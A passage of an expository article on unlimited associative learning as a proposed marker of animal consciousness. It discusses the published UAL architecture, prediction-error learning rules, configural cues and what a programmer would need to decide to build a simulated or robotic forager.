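# Computational and Robotic Models of Unlimited Associative Learning

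## Unlimited associative learning and why its authors ask for models

In unlimited associative learning (UAL), an animal can form a practically endless range of associations because it can learn about combinations of features it has never met, connect events separated in time, build new associations on old ones and quickly revise the value it gives to what it has learned. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose UAL as the sign that consciousness has evolved in a lineage. By consciousness they mean basic subjective experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain, which they think requires neither language nor self-reflection.

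Ginsburg and Jablonka developed the idea over about two decades, most fully in their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, and have since worked on it with the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Most of the debate has been about animals, but the theory also implies that UAL needs a particular internal organisation, which people can draw, simulate and perhaps build. The theory's authors have published diagrams and a proposal for a robot. Many simulations and robots implement parts of the architecture, but nobody appears to have published a running program presented as the whole architecture.

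### Conditioning and prediction error

A hypothetical forager searches an arena of painted cylinders, where only the blue striped one yields food. The forager may be an animal that needs sugar or a small wheeled robot that needs to recharge its battery, so "food" here means either sugar or charge. In classical conditioning, the forager sees the blue striped cylinder shortly before food arrives, and after some repetitions it responds to the sight of the cylinder much as it used to respond to food. The cylinder has become a conditioned stimulus, and the food is the unconditioned stimulus, or reinforcer. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the forager must act, for example by pushing the cylinder, and the food that follows makes it more likely to push again.

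In practice the two kinds of learning usually occur together, since a forager that learns to push the cylinder also learns what the cylinder looks like. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) therefore prefer to separate learning about the world (blue striped things precede food) from learning about oneself (pushing brings food).

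Mere repetition does not produce learning. Prediction error does: the difference between what the forager expected and what it received. Bronfman and colleagues write it as λ − V, where λ is the reward received and V the reward predicted, and in their model the association grows in proportion to the error. The simplest rule of that kind is

ΔV = α(λ − V),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Take α = 0.5 and a reward worth 1. A forager that starts with no expectation predicts 0.5 after the first meal, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, so each meal surprises it half as much as the last and teaches it half as much. If the fourth visit yields nothing, the error is −0.875 and the prediction drops.

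The rule explains an effect called blocking. Suppose the cylinder already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a tone. Food now follows the tone every time, but the forager learns nothing about the tone because there is no error to learn from. Mammalian brains carry a similar error signal. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more than usual after an unexpected reward, at their usual rate after an expected one, and less than usual when an expected reward fails to come.

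### From limited to unlimited

Nothing in the rule calls for a sophisticated learner. A machine with one light sensor and one number in memory could follow it. What sets UAL apart, according to Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, a primer on the theory, is a set of five features:

1. Compound stimuli. The forager learns about blue-with-stripes as a whole and can tell it from a blue spotted cylinder or a yellow striped one.
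2. Novel stimuli. Blue stripes meant nothing to the forager beforehand. They triggered no reflex, and no earlier reward had gone with them.
3. Second-order conditioning. Once the cylinder predicts food, it can serve as a reinforcer itself. If a red lamp regularly lights up before the cylinder appears, the forager comes to value the lamp, and something else can then come to predict the lamp.
4. Trace conditioning. The cylinder vanishes before the food arrives, and the forager connects the two across the empty interval.
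5. Flexible values. If the food goes bad, the forager soon stops pushing the cylinder. Experimenters check for this with outcome devaluation, a test of whether behaviour changes at once when the reward it leads to loses its value.

"Unlimited" means that no animal could form all the associations open to it in a lifetime, though its learning may still be constrained. A simple calculation makes this claim plausible. If objects have ten features and each feature has ten versions, there are ten billion possible objects, and a forager that learned one every second would need more than three centuries to learn them all.

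Birch and colleagues write that the five features "do not *logically* imply each other", and a programmer could write a learner with only one or two of them. In animals, though, they expect the features to occur together. Recognising a half-hidden cylinder means completing a partial pattern, which is already a kind of association, so learning that something else predicts the partial view amounts to second-order conditioning. Comparing two patterns means keeping one in working memory while looking at the other, and working memory also bridges the gap in trace conditioning. These abilities would not help a forager much if it could not revise its values, since a predator may move in beside a good food source. If the features do cluster, damage to the hippocampus, which impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, should also impair second-order conditioning and the learning of novel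 compounds, while perhaps sparing simpler learning.

The definition has changed over the years. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues required only three behavioural conditions: compound stimuli or actions, novelty, and second-order conditioning. They discussed trace conditioning and flexible values but did not make them separate conditions. The latest version, by Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) in *Consciousness*, has four overlapping capacities. It merges compounds with novelty and widens second-order conditioning into a general ability to build on earlier learning, including categorisation and transfer. A program could therefore meet the 2016 conditions and fail the later ones. The 2020 list is the most convenient for testing a model, because each item corresponds to a fairly standard laboratory procedure.

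Limited associative learning lacks the first two features. It is confined to single stimulus features, or to stimuli and actions already tied to reflexes. The sea slug *Aplysia californica* can strengthen or weaken existing links between stimuli that already trigger reflexes, but according to Bronfman and colleagues it cannot give meaning to a neutral stimulus, so it does not meet the novelty requirement. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does not meet the compound requirement. It links each feature of a combination to the reinforcer separately, and nobody has shown it learning that two stimuli are bad separately but good together.

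Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that UAL is found in most vertebrates, in some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies), and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. This suggests that it evolved separately three times, first in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Experimenters have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and the learning of novel compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate studies. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli in any of these animals. In bees and flies, the compound experiments used vision and the second-order ones used smell, so two mechanisms that each fall short of UAL could still explain the results. Birch and colleagues also think that animals such as the pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* lack UAL, but they say future experiments could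 easily overturn this view. The snail has already shown second-order conditioning of a simple taste discrimination.

### A strategy from the study of life

The argument linking unlimited associative learning to experience is adapted from one in research on the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on a definition of life, but the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti found a way to work without one. He listed eight capacities that most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for life: maintaining a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating the internal environment, growth, reproduction and death. He then designed a model, the chemoton, in which three coupled chemical systems produce all eight. A metabolic cycle makes the raw materials, a membrane encloses the whole system, and a self-copying template molecule carries information and regulates the rest.

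Gánti also treated one capacity, unlimited heredity, as a sign that all the others are present. Unlimited heredity is the ability to found lineages that vary in open-ended ways, as DNA allows. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry later developed the idea. Ginsburg and Jablonka call such a trait a transition marker because its presence shows that a major evolutionary transition has been completed. Viruses are only an apparent counterexample. They have unlimited heredity and are arguably not alive, but their heredity is derived from that of living things, since they need living hosts and a world of viruses alone could never have arisen. Birch and colleagues say that UAL would be derived in the same way in any artefact that conscious designers might build.

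Because UAL is a transition marker, its presence is evidence that an animal is conscious, but its absence is not evidence that the animal lacks consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg hold, for instance, that human babies are conscious before they can display UAL, because babies are born with a working brain organisation that evolved through selection for UAL.

The counterpart of Gánti's list for consciousness is a set of eight hallmarks. Birch and colleagues consider them jointly sufficient for consciousness in living organisms and argue that UAL requires at least a basic form of each.

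| Hallmark | What it means | Why UAL needs it, according to Birch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Information from perception, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to these and other systems | To combine information from several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | The animal perceives a blue box, not blueness and boxness | To construct compound stimuli |
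| Selective attention and exclusion | Some stimuli stand out and others recede | To pick a compound out of its background |
| Intentionality | Internal states represent the world and the body | To store links between stimuli, the system must represent them |
| Integration over time | Information persists and accumulates beyond the moment | To learn chains of associations |
| An evaluative system | Stimuli and actions carry positive or negative value | Without it, reinforcement could not work |
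| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and has a body to carry them out | To learn what its actions lead to |
| Self/other registration | The animal distinguishes the effects of its own movements from outside events | To learn about the world and its own actions without confusing them |

The right-hand column is the weakest part of the argument. The primer gives roughly one sentence to each hallmark and says that UAL "plausibly" requires them. Several of these requirements are almost true by definition, since no system can learn from reinforcement without some way of registering it. Others are conjectures about mechanism. It is not obvious, for example, that a learner must broadcast information globally to associate a colour with a smell, and a working model of this could count for or against the theory.

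A separate dispute is whether the hallmarks suffice for consciousness. The 2016 paper listed seven features and called them individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The primer drops the claim of necessity, which makes the list easier to accept, since even someone who thinks all matter is conscious can agree that a creature with all eight hallmarks is. Higher-order theorists such as Richard Brown, Joseph LeDoux and David Rosenthal still reject the claim of sufficiency, because on their view a state becomes conscious only when the system represents that state to itself. Masciari and Carruthers raise a difficulty that bears more directly on models. Even if the full human versions of these capacities suffice, researchers have not agreed how far each can be simplified. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) reply in *The learning-consciousness connection* that the capacities would still suffice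 without language, planning, inner speech and the ability to read other minds. On language, they have support from people who have recovered from aphasia, a loss of language, and report that they were conscious throughout. They concede that the case for mind-reading is less robust. Any simulation would have far simpler versions of the capacities than a human who lacked only these abilities.

### What a model could add

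Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal also complained that the items on the list "have almost nothing to do with one another". Birch and colleagues answer that Gánti's list looks miscellaneous too until one sees the chemoton. They offer a counterpart, the minimal UAL architecture, in which a central association unit exchanges signals with units for perception, action, memory and reinforcement. In 2016 the theory's authors judged that the field was far from a model that would generate the features of consciousness. The primer takes up this gap by asking whether anyone can construct models of systems "minimally sufficient to generate UAL" and model how such systems might have evolved. This question also fits the approach of *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023), which argues that changes in the computational architecture of nervous systems made new kinds of cognition evolvable.

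The chemoton's history gives a fair idea of what to expect. Researchers first turned the diagram into differential equations. Most versions grew and divided in stable cycles, but in one of them small changes in concentration could drastically alter the time between divisions, for reasons that remained unclear. Zachar, Fedor and Szathmáry (2011), in *Two Different Template Replicators Coexisting in the Same Protocell*, then simulated the chemoton as a series of random reaction events and gave it two competing template molecules. The two coexisted even when one polymerised 100 times faster and would be expected to crowd out the other. They did so because both drew on the same metabolism through reversible reactions and the cell kept dividing. Nobody could have confidently predicted this from the diagram. The simulation also showed that the basic chemoton has only limited heredity, since all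 the information it passes on lies in how many templates it has of each length, so a running model of the supporting system can still fall short of the marker that motivated it.

Laboratory chemistry has since gone further. In *Synthesising a minimal cell with artificial metabolic pathways*, Kurisu, Katayama and colleagues (2023) made vesicles that grow and divide over several generations. They liken the system's three units, for energy, an information polymer and a membrane, to Gánti's scheme. However, they supplied the enzymes and membrane molecules ready-made, and the polymer is a form of polyaniline, not DNA. Whether an experiment counts as building the model depends a good deal on what the experimenters supply.

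A diagram of UAL specifies certain parts and connections but leaves open what signals pass along the arrows and how the connections change with experience. A simulation of one part has to fill in those details. It might show, for example, that a given network can tell blue stripes from blue spots, though the modeller usually decides what the network sees and when the reward arrives. A complete simulated agent has to find the cylinder for itself, and its choices determine what it experiences next. It is also the first of these kinds of model that can be given the combined test missing from the animal studies, in which one learner with one memory links a lamp to a vanished cylinder and changes its behaviour when the food goes bad. A robot does all this with a physical body. Its wheels slip, its camera picks up glare, and as it drives forward the cylinder grows in its view just as it would if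 the cylinder were rolling towards it.

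## The published architecture, unit by unit

In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues published a detailed diagram of the architecture, with a caption that follows an animal step by step as it learns. They worked backwards from the learning to the parts it would need. An animal that learns about novel compounds has to combine separate features into a single percept. It also has to give that percept a value, which evolution cannot have fixed in advance because the percept is new. The animal then has to store whole patterns so that it can recognise them later. The diagram has parts for all these jobs and an association unit that connects them.

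The units are functions, and one piece of tissue may perform several of them. Insects, for example, recognise and memorise compound smells in a single structure, the mushroom bodies, where sensory and value signals converge. Similarly, a programmer could implement two units in one network or write each as a separate module.

### What each unit does

| Unit, with its label in the 2016 diagram | Receives | Does | Sends to |
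|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors (R) | Light, pressure, chemicals | Respond to single elements of a stimulus | Primary sensory units |
| Primary sensory units (S) | Receptor signals, and predictions from above | Process one element each, such as colour | Sensory integrating unit or, for food, the reinforcing unit |
| Sensory integrating unit (SIU) | Signals from the primary units, plus memories and context | Builds the compound stimulus and models the world and body | Association unit, motor unit and memory; predictions back to the primary units |
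| Motor integrating unit (MIU) | Information on the body's position and internal state, memories, signals from the reinforcing unit | Combines movements into a compound action | Pattern generators, association unit and memory |
| Reinforcing integrating unit (REIU) | Signals from food and other reinforcers, and the body's internal state | Gives percepts and actions a value | Association unit and motor unit |
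| Association unit (AU) | Output of the three integrating units | Relates percepts, actions and rewards, and updates the model of the world | The links between the sensory and motor units, and memory |
| Memory unit (MEMU) | Patterns from the sensory, motor and association units | Stores whole patterns and recognises them again | Sensory and motor units |
| Central pattern generators (CPG) | Commands from the motor unit | Produce a ready-made movement, such as a bite | Muscles or other effectors |

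Signals travel in both directions between the sensory levels. Bronfman and colleagues use predictive coding, in which a higher level sends down a prediction of what the lower level should be registering, and the lower level sends back the error. For example, if the forager has seen striped cylinders before and now meets one with a bare patch, the sensory integrating unit uses memory to predict stripes all the way round. The primary units send up only the patch, because the rest of the surface matches the prediction.

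The memory unit can fill in missing sensory input. Bronfman and colleagues cite evidence that the human hippocampus identifies a stored pattern from partial input, completes it and sends it to the cortex as a prediction. They also use the unit to interpret a conditioning experiment in which researchers masked pictures so that people did not consciously see them. Masked angry faces produced conditioning, but masked flowers and mushrooms did not. On their interpretation, a degraded signal is too poorly integrated to form a new memory trace (an engram) but can still reactivate an old one. They predict that a new compound stimulus would also produce conditioning when masked if the person had first learned it consciously.

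Every movement changes what the forager senses. The motor unit therefore sends out an efference copy, an internal copy of the motor command used to predict the movement's sensory effects. In nematodes and sea slugs, the copy simply inhibits the reflex that the animal's own movement would otherwise set off. Bronfman and colleagues argue that an animal with long and varied sequences of movement must also keep an up-to-date model of its own body.

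The reinforcing unit takes the state of the body into account. Water is a much stronger reinforcer for a dehydrated animal than for a hydrated one. For a foraging robot, charging should be more reinforcing when the battery is at 10 per cent than at 95.

Learning happens at local links between the sensory and motor integrating units, which the diagram shows as small ellipses. These links are separate from the association unit, which sends them the prediction error.

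### Three learning episodes

The caption covers learning about the world, learning about oneself, and the two together, all with the same units.

In world-learning, the forager looks around at time T1 and sees the blue striped cylinder. Looking is an action, but nothing rewards it. Separate receptors detect the colour, the stripes and the shape, and the sensory integrating unit combines them. At T2 food drops in front of the forager. Another receptor detects the food and, through its own primary unit, excites the reinforcing unit. That unit drives the motor unit, a pattern generator runs, and the forager bites (or, if it is a robot, closes its charging contacts). The association unit, which now receives signals about the cylinder, the movement and the food, updates the model of the world and sends a prediction error to the link between cylinder and movement. The forager expected 0 and received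 1, so the error is 1 and the link strengthens. The memory unit stores the pattern. The next time the forager sees the cylinder, that memory is reactivated and primes the link, so the forager bites before food arrives.

In self-learning, the forager's own movements come first. Bronfman and colleagues imagine an animal that presses a button, turns a dial and jumps. The forager might reverse, turn left and push. Its motor unit assembles the sequence from several pattern generators, and memories of earlier attempts influence the result. When food follows, the association unit relates the sequence to the food and again sends an error to the local link. The memory unit also stores the sequence. The forager learns the sequence as a whole, so it does not come to favour the reversing movement alone or the same three movements in a different order.

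In the combined episode, which the authors consider typical of both classical and instrumental conditioning, the forager drives round a pillar at T1, sees the cylinder at T2 and receives food at T3. It learns both the manoeuvre and the cylinder's appearance. According to the caption, the prediction errors grow stronger at this point, though the authors presumably mean the links.

The forager now has to learn the value of both the manoeuvre and the cylinder from one meal, and the caption does not specify how they share the error. Suppose the forager uses the simple learning rule from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1. If the manoeuvre and the cylinder each have their own prediction and error, both predictions eventually climb to 1. If the forager instead adds the two predictions together before comparing them with the reward, each rises to 0.5 after the first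 meal, and learning stops because the sum is already 1. If it later sees the cylinder without having driven round the pillar, it will expect a reward of only 0.5. The paper's appeal to blocking favours adding the predictions, because a tone presented with a familiar cylinder can fail to gain value only if the cylinder's prediction reduces the error used to update the tone's value.

### What the authors say they left out

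Bronfman and colleagues describe the diagram as schematic and list several things it does not show, the most important of which is second-order conditioning. They title the figure a model of "first-order UAL", which is odd because second-order conditioning was one of their three conditions for UAL. They say the model can readily account for second-order conditioning because a stimulus that has already gained its link can prime a new stimulus, as long as the two occur close together and produce a non-zero prediction error.

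Suppose a red lamp lights up, the familiar cylinder appears, and no food follows. The reward received is zero, so received minus predicted reward is zero at best, and negative if the forager was expecting food. The lamp can gain value only if the sight of the cylinder itself counts as a reward received, which the caption doesn't provide for.

The diagram also omits trace conditioning with long gaps, where the reinforcer follows the stimulus by a minute or more. It shows fewer levels than a brain has. In a brain, the compound at one level becomes a component at the next. For example, blue and stripes make a pattern, the pattern and a shape make a cylinder, and the cylinder and a pillar make a place. The diagram leaves out the constraints that body shape imposes, memory stored by epigenetic changes inside neurons, and the influence of hormones and the immune system on reinforcement. It also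 leaves out the inhibition between competing signals, which in the published account determines how much weight each error signal gets.

Some of these gaps became more serious once Birch and colleagues made trace conditioning and quick revaluation part of the definition. The 2016 diagram therefore shows a less demanding kind of learning than the theory now requires.

### From the 2016 diagram to the minimal architecture

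Later versions are simpler. In the lecture slides *Consciousness as we know it*, Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman (2018) dropped the receptors and pattern generators and redrew the three episodes with a few units, keeping the time labels. In chapter 8 of *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, Ginsburg and Jablonka then built a minimal model, inspired by the chemoton, that also specified the order of inputs and outputs. *Unlimited associative learning* (2020), a summary of the book by the blogger SelfAwarePatterns, describes layered sensory and motor systems joined by association units. In a comment, the blogger adds that the book builds up its toy models gradually.

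In their 2021 reply to critics, Birch and colleagues reduced the book's model to the five units of the minimal UAL architecture, with two-way links between the association unit and the other four. They left out the local links and the time labels. Each unit still contains several levels of processing and has its own synaptic memory and reinforcement mechanisms, but the diagram does not show these.

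The simplification suited their purpose, which was to show how the hallmarks of consciousness fit together and to compare the architecture with global workspace models, in which specialised processors share information through a common hub. They also propose that the architecture is sufficient for conscious experience. The simplified version is less useful than the 2016 diagram for building a learner, because learning depends on the order in which things happen. A program could have five modules with all the right two-way links and still never learn anything, because those links were fixed in advance.

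The minimal architecture differs from a standard global workspace mainly in having no separate attention network. Birch and colleagues think that each unit selects signals itself, by amplifying some and suppressing others. If a striped cylinder and a spotted box are both in view, the signal from the more salient one inhibits the signal from the other, and no further unit has to direct attention to it.

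### Brain structures and a revision for fish

Bronfman and colleagues also matched the units to brain structures in a table. In vertebrates, they assign the integration of percepts and movements to the cortex, the colliculi of the midbrain and the cerebellum. They assign value to many areas, including the basal ganglia, amygdala and hypothalamus, and memory for compounds to the hippocampus, cortex and several others. In insects, the mushroom bodies and the central complex handle both integration and memory and may contribute to value, as may the lateral accessory lobe. In octopuses and other cephalopods, the table lists the vertical lobe under integration, value and memory, and the superior frontal lobe under integration and memory. The match is loose because the same structure often serves several units, and the association unit has no column of its own but is grouped with the sensory and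 motor integrating units. The table gives some reason to think that these animals have the necessary functions, but it does little to support this particular division into units.

Closer anatomical work changed the division. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, compared the minimal architecture with the brains of fish, which have no neocortex. In fish the tectum, part of the midbrain, combines vision with hearing, touch and nearly every other sense except smell, which goes directly to the forebrain. The two streams meet in the fish counterpart of the hippocampus, whose neurons are densely interconnected and whose output eventually reaches motor areas. Zacks and Jablonka conclude that in early vertebrates this structure served as both the memory unit and the association unit, and that the two functions separated later, as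 mammals and birds evolved further layers of integration. They also replace the single reinforcement unit with several value systems, some near the tectum and some in the forebrain.

The revision means that modellers can vary the number of units. A program that merges memory with association would still follow the theory, at least as a model of an early vertebrate. The revision also changes where compounds form. In the 2016 diagram, all the senses meet in the sensory integrating unit, whereas in the fish version, a compound of blue stripes and a smell would presumably form only at the hub.

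In their 2025 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg repeat the point about the double role of memory and call the drawing a "minimal generic toy model". They also add a constraint that the earlier versions lack. They suggest that the representations that matter for experience require processing stages shaped like a bow tie, with a middle layer that has far fewer components than the layers on either side, so that information must pass through it in condensed form. Engineers use similar bottlenecks in artificial neural networks, so the proposal is fairly easy to implement, though Jablonka and Ginsburg do not say how narrow the middle should be.

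### How far the theory depends on predictive processing

Predictive processing is the broader view that brains work mainly by predicting their inputs and correcting the predictions. UAL's proponents have taken different positions on it. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues wrote that the layered coding needed for UAL must be predictive. In 2021 Birch and colleagues called the minimal architecture "compatible with, but not committed to" predictive processing. By 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg again considered predictive coding critical to the system's dynamics, and even "mandatory". Changes in authorship may explain some of this, since Birch co-authored only the 2021 reply, in which he, Ginsburg and Jablonka note that they do not agree on everything.

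The 2016 argument for the stronger position rests on the finding that animals learn from prediction errors, with predictive coding as a general explanation of it. But the errors in that finding concern rewards, and a machine can predict rewards without predicting anything about what it will see. Jablonka and Ginsburg's later argument is better: an animal facing a vast number of possible situations cannot update its picture of the world effectively from incoming signals alone, and needs prior expectations to narrow the search. Researchers could test this in a working model by comparing two foragers in a cluttered arena, one with top-down predictions and one without.

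The choice also affects what the links carry. In Birch and colleagues' predictive reading, the association unit sends out predictions of sensory and motor information, and the other units return errors. In the 2016 caption, an error travels the opposite way, from the association unit to the links that have to change. The two accounts are compatible because the first kind of error corrects a percept and the second is used to learn a value, but a program based on both papers would need both signals.

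### What a programmer would have to decide

The chemoton was easier to turn into equations than the UAL architecture because its arrows stand for chemical reactions, and chemists have standard rules for how fast reactions run. No such rules exist for an arrow between two units of the UAL architecture. Bronfman and colleagues give no unit sizes or learning rates, and their closest approach to an update rule is a sentence about prediction error. Birch and colleagues (2021) add nothing on these points.

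According to the caption, the error depends on a discrepancy signal from the sensory unit and an efference copy from the motor unit, but a note in brackets defines it as the received reward minus the predicted reward, λ − V. Suppose the forager drives towards a cylinder it knows well. The efference copy predicts that the image will grow by a tenth, but the wheels slip and the image grows by only a twentieth. The food still arrives exactly as expected, so λ − V is zero despite the sensory mismatch. If the mismatch counts as the error, the forager will become more inclined to push the cylinder because its wheels slipped. Elsewhere, the paper treats the two errors as different types. The natural solution is to compute them separately, using the reward error to change values and the mismatch to correct the model of the body.

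The learning rule in the caption poses a problem for unlearning, because the link grows in proportion to the magnitude of the error whenever the error is not zero. Suppose the forager again expects 0.875 and finds nothing, with a learning rate of 0.5. A rule that uses the signed error lowers the prediction to about 0.44, whereas one that uses only the magnitude raises it to about 1.31, and then by a further 50% each time the forager finds the cylinder empty again.

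The authors cannot intend this, since they describe dopamine neurons that fire less when an expected reward fails to come. Perhaps they were thinking of surprises that call for a new response. If the cylinder gives the forager a shock, the error is negative, but the forager should still form a strong link between the cylinder and backing away. The size of the error would then determine how much the forager learns, and its movement what it learns. This does not help when food fails to arrive, because there may be no new movement to link. A programmer has to write a rule for that case and choose whether the missing food erases the old link or adds an inhibitory one that leaves the old link intact. Either would stop the pushing, but with the inhibitory link the forager could quickly resume if the food came back.

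It is also unclear where the forager stores its prediction of reward. In the diagram, learning changes the link between a percept and an action. If the strength of that link is also the predicted reward V, a forager that has learned to push the cylinder will keep pushing after the food goes bad, until enough bad meals have weakened the link. To stop at once, it must know what pushing leads to and what that outcome is now worth. Jablonka and Ginsburg now say that the animal should have this knowledge, representing both the connection between its action and the outcome, and the outcome as a goal. No particular unit in the 2016 diagram is assigned that knowledge.

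A related difficulty is that the labels T1, T2 and T3 give an order but no durations. The forager makes its prediction at T1 and receives the reward at T2, so something must hold the prediction in between. Bronfman and colleagues suggest that signals passing back and forth between levels keep a percept active for a while, but they do not say for how long, or whether the predicted reward persists in the same way.

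The description of bodily need is circular. The reinforcing unit monitors the body and assigns values according to how far the body has departed from balance. The association unit computes that departure, but it also needs the reinforcing unit's signal to compute the prediction error. Brains may handle such loops continuously, but a program that runs in steps needs an order of operations. The programmer can make each step's values depend on the departure computed in the previous step, or move that calculation into the reinforcing unit, which already has the information about the body.

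Further choices remain once these are settled:

- How many levels each unit has, and whether a level represents blue with one dedicated element or with a pattern across many.
- How fast links change. A high learning rate lets the forager learn from one meal but makes it fickle when food is unreliable.
- What the forager does before it has learned anything. Self-learning begins with exploration, and the authors give no rule for how varied the movements should be or when to stop trying new ones.
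- When the memory unit stores a new pattern and when it treats a slightly faded cylinder as the old one. The interpretation of the masked pictures implies that storing takes a stronger signal than reactivating, but not how much stronger.
- How strongly competing signals suppress one another. With weak suppression the cylinder and the box may blend into one percept, and with very strong suppression the forager may never notice the box.
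- How long the units exchange signals before the forager acts. Two-way links can settle on an answer, but they can also oscillate or run out of control.

Zacks and Jablonka offer one standard for such choices, which is that there is enough integration within and between units when the animal can show UAL. A programmer can apply this standard by adjusting the settings until the forager passes the learning tests. But it also makes failure hard to interpret, because a forager that never learned the blue striped cylinder might have the wrong architecture, or the right one with a poor learning rate.

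## Learning a combination of features as a whole

The sensory integrating unit has to combine separate signals for blue, stripes and a round shape into one percept, so that the forager can learn about the blue striped cylinder as a whole. Bronfman and colleagues describe this function but don't specify a computation for it. The simplest computation gives each feature its own value and adds the values up, without integrating the features. This is enough for a surprising number of tasks, including the one the forager has faced so far, and the tasks it fails show what the unit has to contribute.

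### Adding up the features

The usual rule for learning such values comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a paper on software for simulating conditioning experiments, write it as

ΔVₓ = αₓβ(λ − ΣV).

Here Vₓ is the value of one feature, αₓ is its salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the reinforcer, λ is the reward received (zero if there is none), and ΣV is the summed value of all the features present. The features present therefore share one error, as the manoeuvre and the cylinder did when the forager added its two predictions. If a blue striped cylinder yields food worth 1, and blue and stripes are equally salient, the value of each levels off at 0.5. The forager pushes an object if the summed value exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise drives on.

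Now suppose that blue objects contain food and striped objects contain food, but objects that are both blue and striped are empty. Psychologists call this problem negative patterning. With A for blue, B for stripes and w for the value of each, the forager has to satisfy four conditions:

- A alone, push: w_A > θ
- B alone, push: w_B > θ
- A and B together, do not push: w_A + w_B ≤ θ
- Neither, do not push: 0 ≤ θ

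The first two conditions together give w_A + w_B > 2θ. The fourth condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ. Therefore w_A + w_B > θ, which contradicts the third condition. No choice of values and threshold can work, however long the forager trains. Without the fourth condition, the proof would fail. With values of −1 and a threshold of −1.5, the forager would handle all three kinds of object correctly, but it would also push when no object was present.

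The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the most food from the one kind of object that never contains any. If the forager meets the three kinds of object equally often and learns at the same rate from food and from its absence, each feature's value fluctuates around one third. The rule adds these values, so the forager expects about two thirds of a meal from the object with both features and one third from an object with either feature alone.

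An extra unit that switches on only when blue and stripes are both present solves the problem. If blue and stripes each have a value of 1 and the extra unit has a value of −2, blue alone adds up to 1, stripes alone to 1, and the two together to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then separates each feature alone from the pair. The same learning rule can find these values, because they are the only ones that leave no error on any trial. Wagner and Rescorla called such a unit a configural cue. An ordinary unit that adds its two inputs and fires above 1.5 can detect the pair, so the forager needs one layer of units between its features and its values.

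### Which tests require more than a sum

Bronfman and colleagues illustrate compound learning with an animal that learns that two stimuli are bad separately but good together. If the experimenter records only whether the animal approaches, the task is positive patterning, and a weighted sum with a threshold can solve it. For example, if each stimulus has a value of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, a learner approaches the pair but neither stimulus alone. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that an animal or a program treats the compound as a whole. The test becomes much stricter if the animal must back away from each stimulus alone, approach the pair and ignore an empty patch of floor. A weighted sum fails this version because if the empty floor scores zero and each stimulus scores below zero, the pair must also score below zero.

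The forager's original task has the same weakness. If only blue striped cylinders yield food, the forager can value blue and stripes separately and push a cylinder whenever their sum is high enough. It would correctly ignore blue spotted and yellow striped cylinders without forming a compound.

| Discrimination | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Can a weighted sum with a threshold solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
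| Positive patterning | AB | A, B | Yes |
| Negative patterning | A, B | AB | No |
| Biconditional | AB, CD | AC, BD | No |

A biconditional discrimination needs a second kind of food source in the arena. Blue striped and yellow spotted cylinders contain food, while blue spotted and yellow striped ones are empty, so each feature goes with food exactly half the time. The four feature values must total more than 2θ to meet the conditions for the two rewarded cylinders, but no more than 2θ to meet those for the two empty ones. No set of values can do both. This proof does not depend on what the forager does when nothing is there, which makes the biconditional problem a cleaner test than negative patterning.

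The distinction affects how we interpret animal experiments. *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres*, a study of tropical butterflies, found that *Dryas iulia* and *Heliconius erato* could both learn positive patterning with coloured feeders. *H. erato*, which has much larger mushroom bodies, was more accurate. However, a butterfly could succeed at this task by adding up colours, without learning the combination as a whole.

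### Simulations with a cue for each compound

Two working programs, both from teams that include Esther Mondragón, use configural cues. *SSCC TD* (Mondragón, Gray and colleagues, 2014) adds them to temporal-difference learning (explained in the next section), a relative of the Rescorla-Wagner rule that updates its predictions at every moment. In this program, a cue exists only while its stimuli overlap in time, or while the fading trace of one overlaps with the next. The program can therefore have separate cues for a lamp followed by a tone and for a tone followed by a lamp.

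Mondragón and colleagues ran the model on an experiment in which animals learned positive patterning faster than negative patterning and found a biconditional discrimination hardest. The model solved all three tasks and also learned positive patterning faster than negative. But unlike the animals, it learned the biconditional discrimination faster than negative patterning.

Negative patterning is probably harder for the program than the biconditional problem because a single cue has to reach −2 to cancel the values of both its parts. In the biconditional problem, the four features settle near 0.25 each, so every pair already predicts about 0.5, and each cue needs to move only about half a unit up or down. The cues also learn slowly, because the program sets a cue's learning rate to the product of the two highest rates among the stimuli. If those rates are 0.1, the cue learns at 0.01, ten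 times more slowly than its parts. Real animals must learn at least partly in some other way.

The PALMS software runs five models of conditioning, including Rescorla-Wagner, and can add configural cues to any of them. Fixman and colleagues used it to simulate an experiment in which people learned biconditional discriminations between compounds whose parts were equally or unequally conspicuous. The original experimenters had expected unequal parts to make the biconditional task harder, but not a simpler task that could be solved from single features. With configural cues, the Rescorla-Wagner model reproduced the difficulty, but only because Fixman and colleagues had given the cues for unequal compounds a lower learning rate. It also wrongly predicted that the simpler task would be harder. A second model, in which attention shifts towards good predictors, predicted that only the simpler task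 would be harder.

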